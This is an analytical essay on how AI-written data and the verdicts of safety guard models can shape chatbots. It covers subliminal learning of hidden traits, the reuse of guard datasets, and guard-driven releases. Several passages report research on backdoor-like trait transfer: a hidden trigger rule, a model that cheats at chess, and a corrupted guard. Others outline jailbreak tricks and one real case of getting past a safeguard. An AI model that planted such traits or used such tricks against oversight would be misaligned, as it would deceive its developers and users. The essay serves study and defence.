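In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire another model's traits from data that seem unrelated to them, which they called subliminal learning. In the best-known version, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers, then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often answers "owl".

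According to Nief and colleagues, the original experiments found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but for only four animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Shared ancestry seemed essential. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note that the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Later work found the effect only in some models and under some conditions. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, got meaningful transfer in only one of four models when they gave the teacher its trait through a prompt. The method failed for more complex ideas, such as the belief that AI is superior to humans. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1. In Qwen, the effect depended heavily on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the instructions used in training,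 but in only 12.9 per cent without them.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights, and concluded that it was an artefact of adapters. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats. A student with all its weights trained chose cats 3 per cent of the time, while one with the smallest possible adapter chose them 87 per cent of the time. But with 500,000 lists, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. Adapters make transfer much easier, but they don't seem to be necessary. Feng and colleagues also saw weak transfer between different base models, so using a different base probably reduces the risk without removing it.

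Dubiński and colleagues transferred traits that would matter more in a guard than a fondness for cats. They trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, and removed anything about letter counting or spelling. Training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent. A control student trained on the ordinary model's answers scored 26.6 per cent. When the researchers trained only some parts of the teacher and the student, the student reached 59.8 per cent.

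They also passed on a hidden rule. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and the student, trained only on number lists, did so for 23.5 per cent of such prompts and for none of those with men's names. In a third experiment, students of a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. The French and chess students learned from their teachers' probabilities for each possible next token. Guard developers normally use finished text, which carries less information, so the letter-counting result is the closest of the three to ordinary practice.

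A model can even pass on a preference without writing anything. Feng and colleagues describe a method that starts with an existing dataset of paired answers. A model scores each pair by how much a prompt about loving owls makes it favour one answer. Training on the highest-scoring pairs passes the love of owls to the trained model. A rule about AI-written text would not cover this, because the AI only chose which examples to keep.

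### What this means for a guard

If the generator for the health guard is slightly too relaxed about advice on doses and shares a base model with the guard, the guard might become too relaxed as well, even if every training example looks correct. Staff who approved the dataset by reading a sample would probably not notice. They also cannot assume the trait will stay dormant in use, because a guard usually runs under the same instructions it saw in training.

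None of these experiments trained a guard, though. Their students learned to write what the teacher had written, whereas most guards learn to judge a message, so they read the generator's text without imitating it. Hidden traits seem less likely to get through if the label comes from a constitution, because the guard then doesn't directly copy the generator's output. They may be more likely to get through if the generator also sets the labels. LLaDA-Guard is closer to the experiments than most guards, because its training rewards it for reconstructing the message as well as judging it. But Lek and colleagues trained it on existing public datasets, so there is no particular reason to suspect that LLaDA passed anything on to it.

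Claude helps write the training data for Anthropic's guards, and one of those guards is a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. But an outsider can't tell from the shared name whether the generator and the guard started from the same weights, which is the condition that matters most. A regulator worried about hidden traits would have to ask Anthropic.

Even in the worst case, subliminal learning moves the trait from the generator to the guard, and the chatbot's weights don't change. It is therefore a reason to doubt the guard's quality, but it doesn't show that guard data improves the chatbot.

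Ordinary shared mistakes may be a bigger problem than hidden signals. A guard is useful only if it catches what the chatbot gets wrong:

share of harmful requests that succeed = share the chatbot answers × share of those that the guard misses

Suppose that, of all harmful requests, the chatbot answers 10 per cent and the guard misses 10 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1 per cent of harmful requests succeed. If the guard misses exactly the requests that the chatbot answers, 10 per cent succeed, the same as with no guard. The guard would score the same in both cases if it were tested alone.

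If neither model can recognize a slang name for a drug, the guard won't flag a request that uses it, but the chatbot probably can't give a useful answer either. Shared mistakes are more dangerous when both models interpret the request correctly but misclassify it as harmless.

The available evidence is mildly reassuring. Anthropic's updated 2025 guards, trained on data written with Claude's help, stopped nearly all the synthetic attacks that got past Claude's own training, so the guards and Claude shared few blind spots on those attacks. But Anthropic did not compare these guards with guards trained on another company's data. In its newer system, Anthropic found that the probe and the text guard each caught things the other missed, which is a good reason to use both.

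Choi and colleagues chose ExpGuard's three labelling models from different developers so that all three would be less likely to misread the same technical term. This probably helps, although models from different developers learn from much of the same public text and could still give the same wrong answer.

### From most to least separate

The case for exempting guards relied mainly on their being narrow, but the separation test checks only whether they are separate from the chatbot. A guard can have either property without the other. gpt-oss-safeguard has its own weights and runs alone, but it can apply almost any policy, while a probe does one small job but can't run without the chatbot.

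The rows below rank guards by how much they share with the chatbot they check. A real guard can fit more than one row. For example, a developer could build one by training a copy of the chatbot on data the chatbot wrote.

| Design, from most to least separate | What the guard shares with the chatbot | Can it run without the chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| Text guard from an unrelated base model, with data from people or an unrelated generator | Perhaps some of the same public training text | Yes |
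| Text guard from an unrelated base model, with data the chatbot wrote | The chatbot's idea of what harmful requests look like | Yes |
| Text guard fine-tuned from a copy of the chatbot | Much of its knowledge, many of its habits, and the conditions for subliminal learning if the chatbot also wrote the data | Yes |
| Activation probe | Every calculation up to the layer it reads | No |
| Adapter that is on only while checking messages | All the original weights | No |
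| Chatbot prompted to check messages itself | Everything | No, because it is the chatbot |

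## How a guard's data and verdicts can reach the guarded model's training

After training a guard, a developer still has the dataset, and the record of the guard's verdicts grows with use. Both are useful for training chatbots. Even a guard with its own weights and an unrelated base model can therefore change the chatbot it checks, if the developer uses the guard's data or verdicts to train that chatbot.

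### From a guard's dataset to a chatbot's

The best-documented case comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes training data along with its models. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard and the dataset built for it, WildGuardMix. The training set has 86,759 items, of which 48,783 are user messages alone and 37,976 pair a message with an answer. Most are synthetic, and GPT-4 did much of the labelling. In a sample of 500 items, its labels matched those of human annotators 92 per cent of the time on whether a message was harmful, and 82 per cent of the time on whether an answer was.

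An inspector who looked at the project when the paper came out in June 2024 would probably have said it passed the separation test. But by November the institute was using the same messages to fine-tune a chatbot, as *Tulu 3* (2024) describes. It used them again for the models in *Olmo 3* (2025). Both projects also used WildJailbreak, a related dataset that the institute made for training chatbots.

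| Chatbot | WildGuardMix messages in fine-tuning | WildJailbreak messages | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 939,344 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7 billion weights | 38,315 | 41,100 | 2,268,468 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion weights | 36,673 | 40,002 | 2,253,916 |

Fairly weak models wrote the original answers in WildGuardMix, so Tulu 3's developers had GPT-4o write new ones, and Olmo 3's developers used DeepSeek R1. One of the weak models was OLMo-7B-Instruct, an ancestor of Olmo 3. If Olmo 3's developers had kept its answers, Olmo 3 would have trained on an earlier Olmo model's writing, taken from a guard's dataset.

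The separation test's exemption ends when the old messages start to train a chatbot, even if they are paired with new answers. A company might argue that the new answers make it a new dataset, but this seems weak because the messages determine which situations the chatbot learns to handle, and much of the work went into writing them.

Tulu 3's developers measured the effect of the safety data by fine-tuning an eight-billion-weight model again without it. The model's average score on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7. Its average on the other eleven tests, on subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, fell only from 57.1 to 56.5. The developers removed three datasets at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from WildGuardMix.

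An experiment in *Olmo 3* complicates this result's suggestion that guard data makes a chatbot safer without making it more capable. The developers started with 100,000 examples of reasoning problems and added up to 100,000 safety examples. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness in conversation, rose from 19.0 to 33.0, while one of its coding scores fell from 35.4 to 31.7. Adding ordinary conversations raised the AlpacaEval score further, to 38.5, so the safety examples probably helped mainly because the original mix had so little conversation. Still, a regulator couldn't assume that safety data affects only safety.

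Guard data suits chatbot training because both kinds of model have to learn to tell harmful messages from harmless ones. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced WildJailbreak, a chatbot trained on the full mixture refused 1.6 per cent of harmless messages written to look like jailbreaks, while one trained on only the harmful examples refused 54.4 per cent. The harmless lookalikes that stop a guard from raising false alarms also stop a chatbot from refusing too much.

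Once a dataset is public, its makers can't control who trains on it. *Nile-Chat* (2025), a paper on chatbots for Egyptian Arabic, lists WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak as parts of a training mixture based on Tulu's. Nandwana and colleagues used WildGuard's data to train Roblox's guard, a use the separation test would allow. Data also moves in the other direction, from assistants to guards. Rao and colleagues took some of their messages from human preference data that Anthropic had published for training assistants.

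### Three answers and one guard

A guard's verdicts can affect a chatbot's weights even if its dataset never does. Suppose a user asks the health chatbot whether to double their blood pressure tablets. The chatbot has three possible answers:

- A: ask a pharmacist (probability 0.6)
- B: a general explanation of how doctors set doses (probability 0.3)
- C: double the dose (probability 0.1)

C is harmful, and the guard blocks it nine times in ten. To be precise, suppose that C covers ten equally likely wordings of the same bad advice and the guard misses one of them. C then gets past the guard with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The probability that any answer passes is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.01 = 0.91. Dividing by 0.91 gives each answer's share of those that pass:

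- A: 0.6 / 0.91 = 0.659
- B: 0.3 / 0.91 = 0.330
- C: 0.01 / 0.91 = 0.011

Suppose the developer collects many answers that pass the guard, fine-tunes the chatbot on them and then removes the guard. Fine-tuning pushes a model to give each answer as often as it appears in the training data. If the training worked perfectly, the new chatbot would give A, B and C with probabilities 0.659, 0.330 and 0.011.

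| Arrangement | A | B | C | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot, no guard | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Original chatbot, with a refusal when the guard blocks an answer | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Original chatbot, which tries again until an answer passes | 0.659 | 0.330 | 0.011 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned chatbot, no guard | 0.659 | 0.330 | 0.011 | 0 |

The last two rows are identical, so a user couldn't tell which system had answered. Most real guards work more like the second row, where the user gets C slightly less often and sometimes gets no answer. In either case, the separation test exempts the guard but not the fine-tuning, although the two have nearly the same effect on the advice people receive. The test identifies where the developer stored a change, but shows little about how the whole system behaves.

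Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, give the same calculation in general form:

*p*⁺(*y*) = *p*(*y*) × *φ*(*y*) / *α*

Here *p*(*y*) is the probability that the chatbot gives answer *y*, and *φ*(*y*) is 1 if the guard accepts it and 0 if not. The number *α* is the total probability of an accepted answer, which is 0.91 for the question about tablets. Lee and colleagues prove that, among chatbots that give only accepted answers, *p*⁺ is the closest to the original. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, which is −ln(0.91), or about 0.09, in this example. The old chatbot and the guard's verdicts are therefore enough to specify a new chatbot with probabilities *p*⁺.

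They also built a version of this. Their method, ThinkSafe, has four steps:

1. For each harmful request, the researchers add an instruction telling the chatbot that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. They leave harmless requests as they are.
2. The chatbot writes an answer to each request, including its reasoning.
3. Llama Guard 3 reads the answers, and the researchers discard any that it classes as unsafe.
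4. They fine-tune the chatbot on the rest, using an adapter.

For the four-billion-weight version of Qwen3, the share of harmful answers on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, fell from 38.2 to 9.6 per cent. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 74.5 to 77.2 per cent. The adapter is active whenever the chatbot answers, so it effectively changes the guarded model.

The guard probably accounts for only part of the improvement. When Lee and colleagues left out the instruction to refuse and relied on filtering, the eight-billion-weight model got slightly worse. Its safety score, which averages harmful answers and needless refusals, rose from 19.6 to 21.3, where lower is better. ThinkSafe lowered it to 4.5. The version without the instruction sampled five answers to each request and kept the request only if all five passed. Under that rule, a request that the chatbot answers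 safely 91 per cent of the time is kept 62 per cent of the time, while one that it answers safely half the time is kept only 3 per cent of the time. The training data therefore came mostly from requests the chatbot already handled well. A perfectly fine-tuned chatbot would match the guarded one, but a developer can easily fall far short of that.

The published gains may also be overstated, because Llama Guard 3 filtered the training answers and also scored three of the four safety tests. If it misses a kind of harmful answer, such answers can stay in the training data and also count as safe in the test results. In Hu's comparison, this guard missed about a third of harmful examples.

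### A guard's score as a reward

A developer can also use the guard's score as the reward in reinforcement learning. Ilin and colleagues at Apple did this with the model that wrote their guard's training data, but here the model that earns the reward is the chatbot itself. *Tulu 3* gives the standard objective, which is to maximise the average reward minus *β* times the KL divergence from the original model. The best possible result has a simple form:

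new probability of *y* is proportional to *p*(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*)

Here *r*(*y*) is the reward for answer *y*, and a smaller *β* lets the chatbot change more. If the reward is 1 for a passing answer and 0 for a blocked one, a small *β* moves the shares toward the filtered values of 0.659, 0.330 and 0.011. Training removes the nine wordings of C that the guard blocks but keeps the tenth, which earns the full reward.

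If the reward is the guard's score instead of its final verdict, small differences in score that have no effect on a filter can greatly change the chatbot's behaviour. Suppose the guard's safety score is 0.99 for A, 0.80 for B, 0.55 for the wording of C it misses and 0.10 for its other nine wordings. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 passes both A and B, so the difference between their scores has no effect. If the same scores are used as rewards with *β* set to 0.1, the trained chatbot gives A with probability 0.930, B with probability 0.070 and C with probability 0.0002. It has almost stopped giving C, but it has also mostly stopped giving B, a harmless and useful answer that the guard permits.

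Lee and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen3 model this way as a comparison for ThinkSafe. The reward combined the guard's safety score, between 0 and 1, with a check of the answer's format.

| Version of Qwen3-0.6B | Safety score (lower is better) | Average on reasoning tests | Hours of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.2 | 45.0 | None |
| Guard's score as reward | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
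| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.1 |

Both methods made the model safer and left its reasoning about as good as before. These results are for one very small model, so they don't show that a guard's score is a poor reward in general. They do show that using a guard to train a model takes about a day on two H100 chips, so compute is no obstacle.

The separation test is hard to apply here. The chatbot is never trained on the guard's AI-written training data, but that data shapes the guard's scores, which change the chatbot's weights. A court would have to decide how many steps of cause and effect to follow.

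### Choosing what the next model reads

The same problem is more serious in pretraining, a chatbot's first large training run. A developer can use a guard to score every document in the training text, then discard the ones it rates dangerous. A chatbot trained on the remaining text would learn less about chemical weapons, which is a bigger change than learning to refuse questions about them.

The separation test, read literally, permits this. The AI-written data trained only the guard, and the guarded chatbot keeps its old weights because the company is building a different model from scratch. But the guard would have influenced every weight in the successor. A company could also use the same guard to check the successor, a model whose training it had influenced.

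An illustration gives a sense of scale. Suppose the training text has 6 trillion tokens, roughly as many as Olmo 3 learned from, and 0.1 per cent of it is harmful. If the guard catches 95 per cent of harmful text and wrongly removes 0.38 per cent of the rest, the same rates as in the earlier example of a million chats, the totals are:

| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | 5.7 billion tokens | 0.3 billion tokens |
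| Harmless text | About 23 billion tokens | About 5,971 billion tokens |

The developer loses less than half of one per cent of the text. Lee and colleagues show for filtered answers that if a filter removes a share *s* of the material, the average of any score between 0 and 1 across that material can change by at most *s*, and the same bound applies here. But the loss could still be large in one subject. If chemistry made up 30 billion tokens and most of the false alarms fell there, the successor would lose most of its chemistry text. This could happen, because the false alarms from Anthropic's 2025 guards were more noticeable on chemistry questions. The 300 million harmful tokens that remain might also teach the successor a good deal.

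These figures are only illustrative, and guards trained on chats may do worse on textbooks and web pages. To measure how filtering affects harmful knowledge and general ability, researchers would have to pretrain one model on the full text and another on the filtered text. Lee and colleagues' experiments can't show this because they start with models that have already finished pretraining.

The compute needed would also affect how a developer used the guard. A guard uses about two FLOP per weight for each token it reads, so one with eight billion weights would need about 10²³ FLOP to read 6 trillion tokens. A developer would probably have a much smaller classifier discard the obvious cases and send only doubtful documents to the guard, as Anthropic's probe does with chats.

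### Learning from blocked conversations

A guard in use collects something a synthetic dataset can only imitate, which is a record of how real people try to get harmful answers. A developer can use each blocked answer as an example of what the next chatbot shouldn't write. Direct preference optimisation, a method that Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 both use, learns from pairs of better and worse answers. If A is the better answer and the blocked C is the worse one, the loss for the pair is:

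loss = −ln σ(*β* × [ln(*p*_new(A) / *p*_old(A)) − ln(*p*_new(C) / *p*_old(C))])

σ is the function that turns a probe's total into a probability. Before training, the new and old probabilities are equal, so the loss is −ln(0.5), about 0.69. If training raises A from 0.60 to 0.65 and lowers C from 0.10 to 0.01, the loss falls to about 0.09 with *β* set to 1. The method needs only a log of what the guard blocked, so the guard doesn't have to be running.

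A limited search found no published case of a company training a successor on conversations that its own guard had blocked. The closest is the work behind WildJailbreak. The researchers took conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged from two public collections of real chatbot conversations. They gave the users' messages to a lightly trained chatbot and kept the roughly 16,850 that produced an answer Llama Guard judged harmful. GPT-4 then found 105,438 uses of tricks in these messages, such as opening with a content warning or disguising the request as a joke, and the researchers grouped them into about 5,700 distinct types.

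Language models combined these tricks into new jailbreaks, which went into WildJailbreak and then into the training data for Tulu 3 and Olmo 3. So two guards' verdicts decided which conversations would shape the training of later chatbots. Those conversations were with other companies' chatbots, and the researchers passed on only the tricks, not whole conversations. But a company could follow the same steps with its own logs, and might have a strong reason to. Anthropic lists training models to resist disguised requests as a direction for future research, and successful attacks on its guards would be obvious material for that.

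A developer who skipped the second check would risk teaching the successor the guard's mistakes. In the earlier example of a million chats, only one flagged chat in five was harmful, so a chatbot trained to refuse everything flagged would mostly be learning to refuse harmless questions.

### Does it matter where the change is stored?

The Allen Institute's work includes a real version of the three-answer example. Rao and colleagues put WildGuard around a chatbot and cut the success rate of jailbreak attacks from 79.8 to 2.4 per cent. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports that training a chatbot on WildJailbreak cut the rate from 71.0 to 1.7 per cent without a guard. The two tests used different chatbots and attacks, and the attacks in the second test resembled the training data. On jailbreaks from another source, the trained chatbot's rate fell only from 66 to 14 per cent. Even so, the results are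 similar enough that a drafter might wonder why one method should be exempt and the other not.

A good reply is that where a change is stored affects what people can do about it later. If an operator removes the guard from the health chatbot, the probability of C returns to 0.1 and nothing else changes. An inspector can test a text guard separately, and a developer can replace it, as Anthropic did with its 2025 guards. A guard also doesn't start a chain of successors, because the next chatbot starts from the old chatbot's weights or from scratch, and learns nothing from a filter that was outside the old one.

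The reply works well for a guard whose data and verdicts stay with it, but reusing the dataset removes most of these advantages. An operator can switch off a guard immediately but can't remove WildGuardMix's influence on Tulu 3 that way. The developers had to fine-tune the model again without the safety data to find out what effect it had. The final fine-tuning run took six hours on 32 chips for the smaller version of Tulu 3 and 50 hours on 64 chips for the larger one. Inspectors can at least read WildGuardMix because it is public, but they would have less to examine if a company kept its data private.

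If the guard's score was the reward in the chatbot's training, the guard's judgement still affects the chatbot after the guard is replaced. Suppose the company finds that the guard scored general explanations like B too harshly. Replacing the guard corrects future verdicts, but the chatbot keeps avoiding such explanations until the company retrains it. Inspecting the new guard wouldn't reveal the problem, because the old guard caused it.

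Filtering during pretraining is the hardest to undo. A developer could train the model further on chemistry text that was wrongly removed, but reversing the filter completely would mean repeating the whole run. For a model like the larger Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights and 6.2 trillion training tokens, that would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would allow for a single run.

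Timing matters most with logs, because the guard stays as separate from the guarded model as before until the company trains a successor on the blocked conversations. The company can delete those conversations before then, but deleting them after training does not change the successor.

A guard's ease of removal is also a weakness, because anyone who downloads an open chatbot can leave its guard out and get C one time in ten. A change in the weights stays with the model wherever it goes, although Lee and colleagues note that later fine-tuning can wear down a chatbot's safety training. A legislator who cared only about harmful answers might reasonably prefer the change to be in the weights. The case for keeping it outside them depends on caring whether each model helps to produce a better one.

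In the three-answer example, the chain continues past the first round only if the developer gets a better guard. Filtering again with the same guard changes nothing, because the fine-tuned chatbot gives only answers that the guard already passes. The wording of C that the guard missed stays at 0.011. If each new guard caught nine-tenths of the harmful answers that the last one missed, C would fall to about 0.0011 in the second round and 0.00011 in the third. Each improvement to the guard would then improve the chatbot, and those improvements would come from AI-written guard data.

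A would remain twice as likely as B throughout. Filtering only moves probability between answers that the chatbot could already give. The chain looks fairly harmless when C is bad medical advice, but the arithmetic is the same if A and B are correct solutions to a programming problem and C is a wrong one. A flexible guard like gpt-oss-safeguard could supply those verdicts too. The chatbot would then get better at programming, and a developer could keep the chain going by choosing harder problems for each round.

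## Whether better guards bring more capable AI into use

A guard could speed up AI progress even if the company builds it from an unrelated base model, deletes the training data afterwards and never trains a chatbot on the guard's verdicts. If having the guard makes the company willing to release a model it would otherwise have withheld, the income from that model helps pay for a successor.

The argument works only if the company would have withheld the model without the guard. There is some evidence on this from recent releases, but most of it comes from the developers, who have an interest in presenting their safeguards as strong.

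### Releases that depended on guards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections against theft of the model's weights and against its use for weapons of mass destruction. ASL-3 is part of a voluntary policy. Under policies of this type, a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and commits to withholding any that are too risky until protections are in place, as the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* explains.

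According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the policy required the stronger protections unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below the danger threshold. Guards trained on synthetic conversations about these weapons were the main barrier against misuse. If people discovered a new jailbreak, Anthropic planned to repair the guards by having AI generate similar jailbreaks and training a new guard on them.

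Anthropic hadn't determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections, and said it might remove them if the model proved to be below the threshold. So the release may have been safe without them. But they probably made it permissible under the company's own policy, because Anthropic had not yet ruled out the danger. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under the ordinary standard.

The evidence from 2026 is more direct. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to about 50 organisations for defensive work. In a statement quoted on Willison's weblog, the company said it needed better safeguards before ordinary users could have models of this class. On 2 June, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet developed these safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

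A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* described the safeguards as "now robust enough for a general release". *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's head of product management said the main reason for the timing was growing confidence in the guardrails.

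The statements of 2 and 9 June are hard to reconcile. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before launch, so the safeguards were presumably almost ready on 2 June. The company's standard for "robust enough" may also have been more flexible than it sounded. Nolan notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the launch, though outsiders can't tell how much that mattered.

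Fable 5 was soon unavailable again. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to it, after learning that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it trained a new guard that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the model returned the next day.

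The new guard was one of several reasons for the return. Anthropic also showed that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and it offered the government earlier access to future models. But the company says it set the guards to block many requests that are probably harmless "in the interest of making the model's other capabilities widely available".

The successors, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only vetted people and organisations have direct access to Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic treats the model as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It lists real-time guards first among its protections against this, followed by controls on who is exempt from the guards, a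 bug bounty, rapid responses to jailbreaks and security against theft.

Guards seem to have had a smaller part in the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for this reason. OpenAI's protections combine trained refusals, guards and later analysis of misuse, and for Astra the company did further work on the refusals. Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limits advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first.

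That gain in refusals came from changes to Astra's own weights, so the separation test wouldn't exempt any AI-written data OpenAI used to achieve it. An exemption for separate guards would cover only part of what made this release possible.

Safeguards can also allow training to resume. On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement-learning run for future versions of Astra, after setting stricter safety and security requirements. Restarting the run is closer to what a ban would target than any release is, because the run is meant to produce a better model. But the safeguards OpenAI describes for training include isolation, network controls and monitoring, and a filter on users' chats would not have replaced them.

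### Use, revenue and technical gains

Releasing a model can contribute to AI progress through wider use, revenue and direct technical gains. A ban on AI improving AI targets the technical gains.

Wider use gives more people access to a model but doesn't make the model more capable. Stripe, a payments company, told Anthropic that Fable 5 took a day to make a change throughout a 50-million-line codebase, which would have taken a team more than two months. Customers could use the same skill to build AI systems, and some of that work would fairly literally be AI improving AI. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 designed and trained a machine-learning model for genomics that outperformed a recently published one 100 times its size.

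But Anthropic did that genomics work itself, and a company doesn't need a public filter to use its own model. Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 from the public and still used the same model to help build the next one. The loop of AI improving AI that worries drafters probably runs mainly inside the companies, where a guard on public traffic makes little difference. Anthropic looks for signs of this loop by measuring its own research, and says Mythos 5.1 has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress.

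How much revenue a release adds depends on what the company would have sold instead. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, twice the price of Claude Opus 4.8. A job that reads 100,000 tokens and writes 20,000 costs $2 on Fable 5 and $1 on Opus 4.8. A million such jobs bring in $2 million, but if the customers would otherwise have used Opus 4.8, the release adds only $1 million, before running costs.

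Serving those customers also uses chips that could have trained a successor. Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it when capacity allowed. Over several years, though, the revenue surely helps pay for more capable models. So does the revenue from anything else that makes a chatbot sell better, such as a lower price or a nicer app. A ban that covered every such improvement would no longer be about AI improving AI.

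Direct technical gains come from reusing the guard's data, verdicts or logs to train another model, and a release produces far more logs. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, but says it won't use the data to train new Claude models. If it keeps that promise, the Fable 5 release adds little to these gains. One of the guards works against AI improving AI by detecting attempts to collect Fable 5's answers in bulk to train competing models, a practice known as distillation.

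### Would companies wait without guards?

People who want slower AI progress can fairly point out that the lack of a good guard kept Mythos-class models from the public for about two months, and that a better guard ended the delay. That was a loss for anyone who thinks such models are dangerous even when nobody misuses them.

However, guards also reduce the misuse of models that would exist anyway. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, and warned that they might release them without adequate safeguards. A rule that made guards harder to build would not stop those releases. Even an imperfect guard can limit the harm, because attackers have to disguise their requests, which can make the model's answers worse. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks cut a model's score on a test of advanced science from 74 per cent to as low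 as 32 per cent.

The disagreement is largely about how companies would respond to weaker guards. They might delay release, as Anthropic did in April, or they might decide that a weaker guard was good enough. Voluntary policies leave that decision to companies under commercial pressure to release. A legislature that wants to delay releases could restrict them directly, without having to predict how companies would respond.

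The release argument applies equally to a guard trained only on human-written examples. Such a guard would take longer to build, but once it worked, the company would have the same reason to release the model. The argument is therefore a poor reason to single out AI-written guard data.

### General ability and guard accuracy

A guard might also contribute to AI progress if making it more accurate required a more capable base model. Safety work would then depend on, and encourage, work on general ability. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren, Basart and colleagues, gives a related warning that developers could present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety if safety tests mostly measured ability.

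They collected many language models' scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. They combined these into one ability score per model using principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. They then measured how closely the ranking by ability matched the ranking on each safety test. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, the rank correlation is:

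ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are the same, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. Scores on many safety tests, including tests of truthfulness and moral judgement, were closely correlated with ability. Resistance to jailbreaks was much less correlated with it, and more capable models did worse on tests of hazardous knowledge. These results come from models that are now more than two years old, and the study was about general models rather than guards.

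No later study seems to have applied this method to guard models. A rough version can use the F1 scores of the six guards that Abdullahi and colleagues tested in English and African languages, with each guard's size as a crude substitute for its ability. If guards of equal size share their average rank, Σ*d*² is 8 and ρ is about 0.8 when the rules and conversations are both in English, while Σ*d*² is 28 and ρ is about 0.2 when both are in an African language. Six guards are far too few to establish a pattern. The two largest are also versions of the same model, gpt-oss-safeguard, so that model's design may explain the English result better than size does.

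Comparisons are more informative when the models come from the same project or were tested side by side. The scores below are out of 100, and each model's number of weights is in brackets.

| Test | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 1.0, average F1 on seven test sets | 90.9 (0.8 billion) | 92.0 (4 billion) |
| Ilin and colleagues' comparison, F1 on ToxicChat | 23.1 (0.3 billion) | 20.7 (7 billion) |
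| The same comparison, F1 on WildGuard's test | 79.3 (0.3 billion) | 73.5 (7 billion) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, labelling under several policies | 43.6 (20 billion) | 46.3 (120 billion) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, F1 in Abdullahi and colleagues' English test | 97.3 (20 billion) | 95.1 (120 billion) |

The larger version of *HaloGuard 1.0* has five times as many weights as the smaller one and scores 1.1 points higher, with a false-alarm rate of 3.5 per cent instead of 4.3. Its developers report that the smaller version outscores other open guards with up to 27 billion weights. They attribute most of its apparent misses to wrong labels in the test sets, so a one-point difference may mean little. Ilin and colleagues chose their 300-million-weight model partly because it outscored a model more than twenty times its size, although both did badly on ToxicChat.

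In this size range, a guard's training data and design seem to matter at least as much as its size. Developers can therefore improve guards without waiting for more capable base models, which weakens the worry that guard research is really general AI research.

A small guard can check a much more capable model if it blocks a whole subject, because it only has to detect that a question is about biology, not assess whether the answer would work. Fable 5's guards came close to this at launch by sending most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8. Anthropic wants to narrow those blocks so scientists can use the model. Separating dangerous research from useful research within a subject takes more expertise, and future guards may need more capable base models to do it.

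### What a misuse filter leaves open

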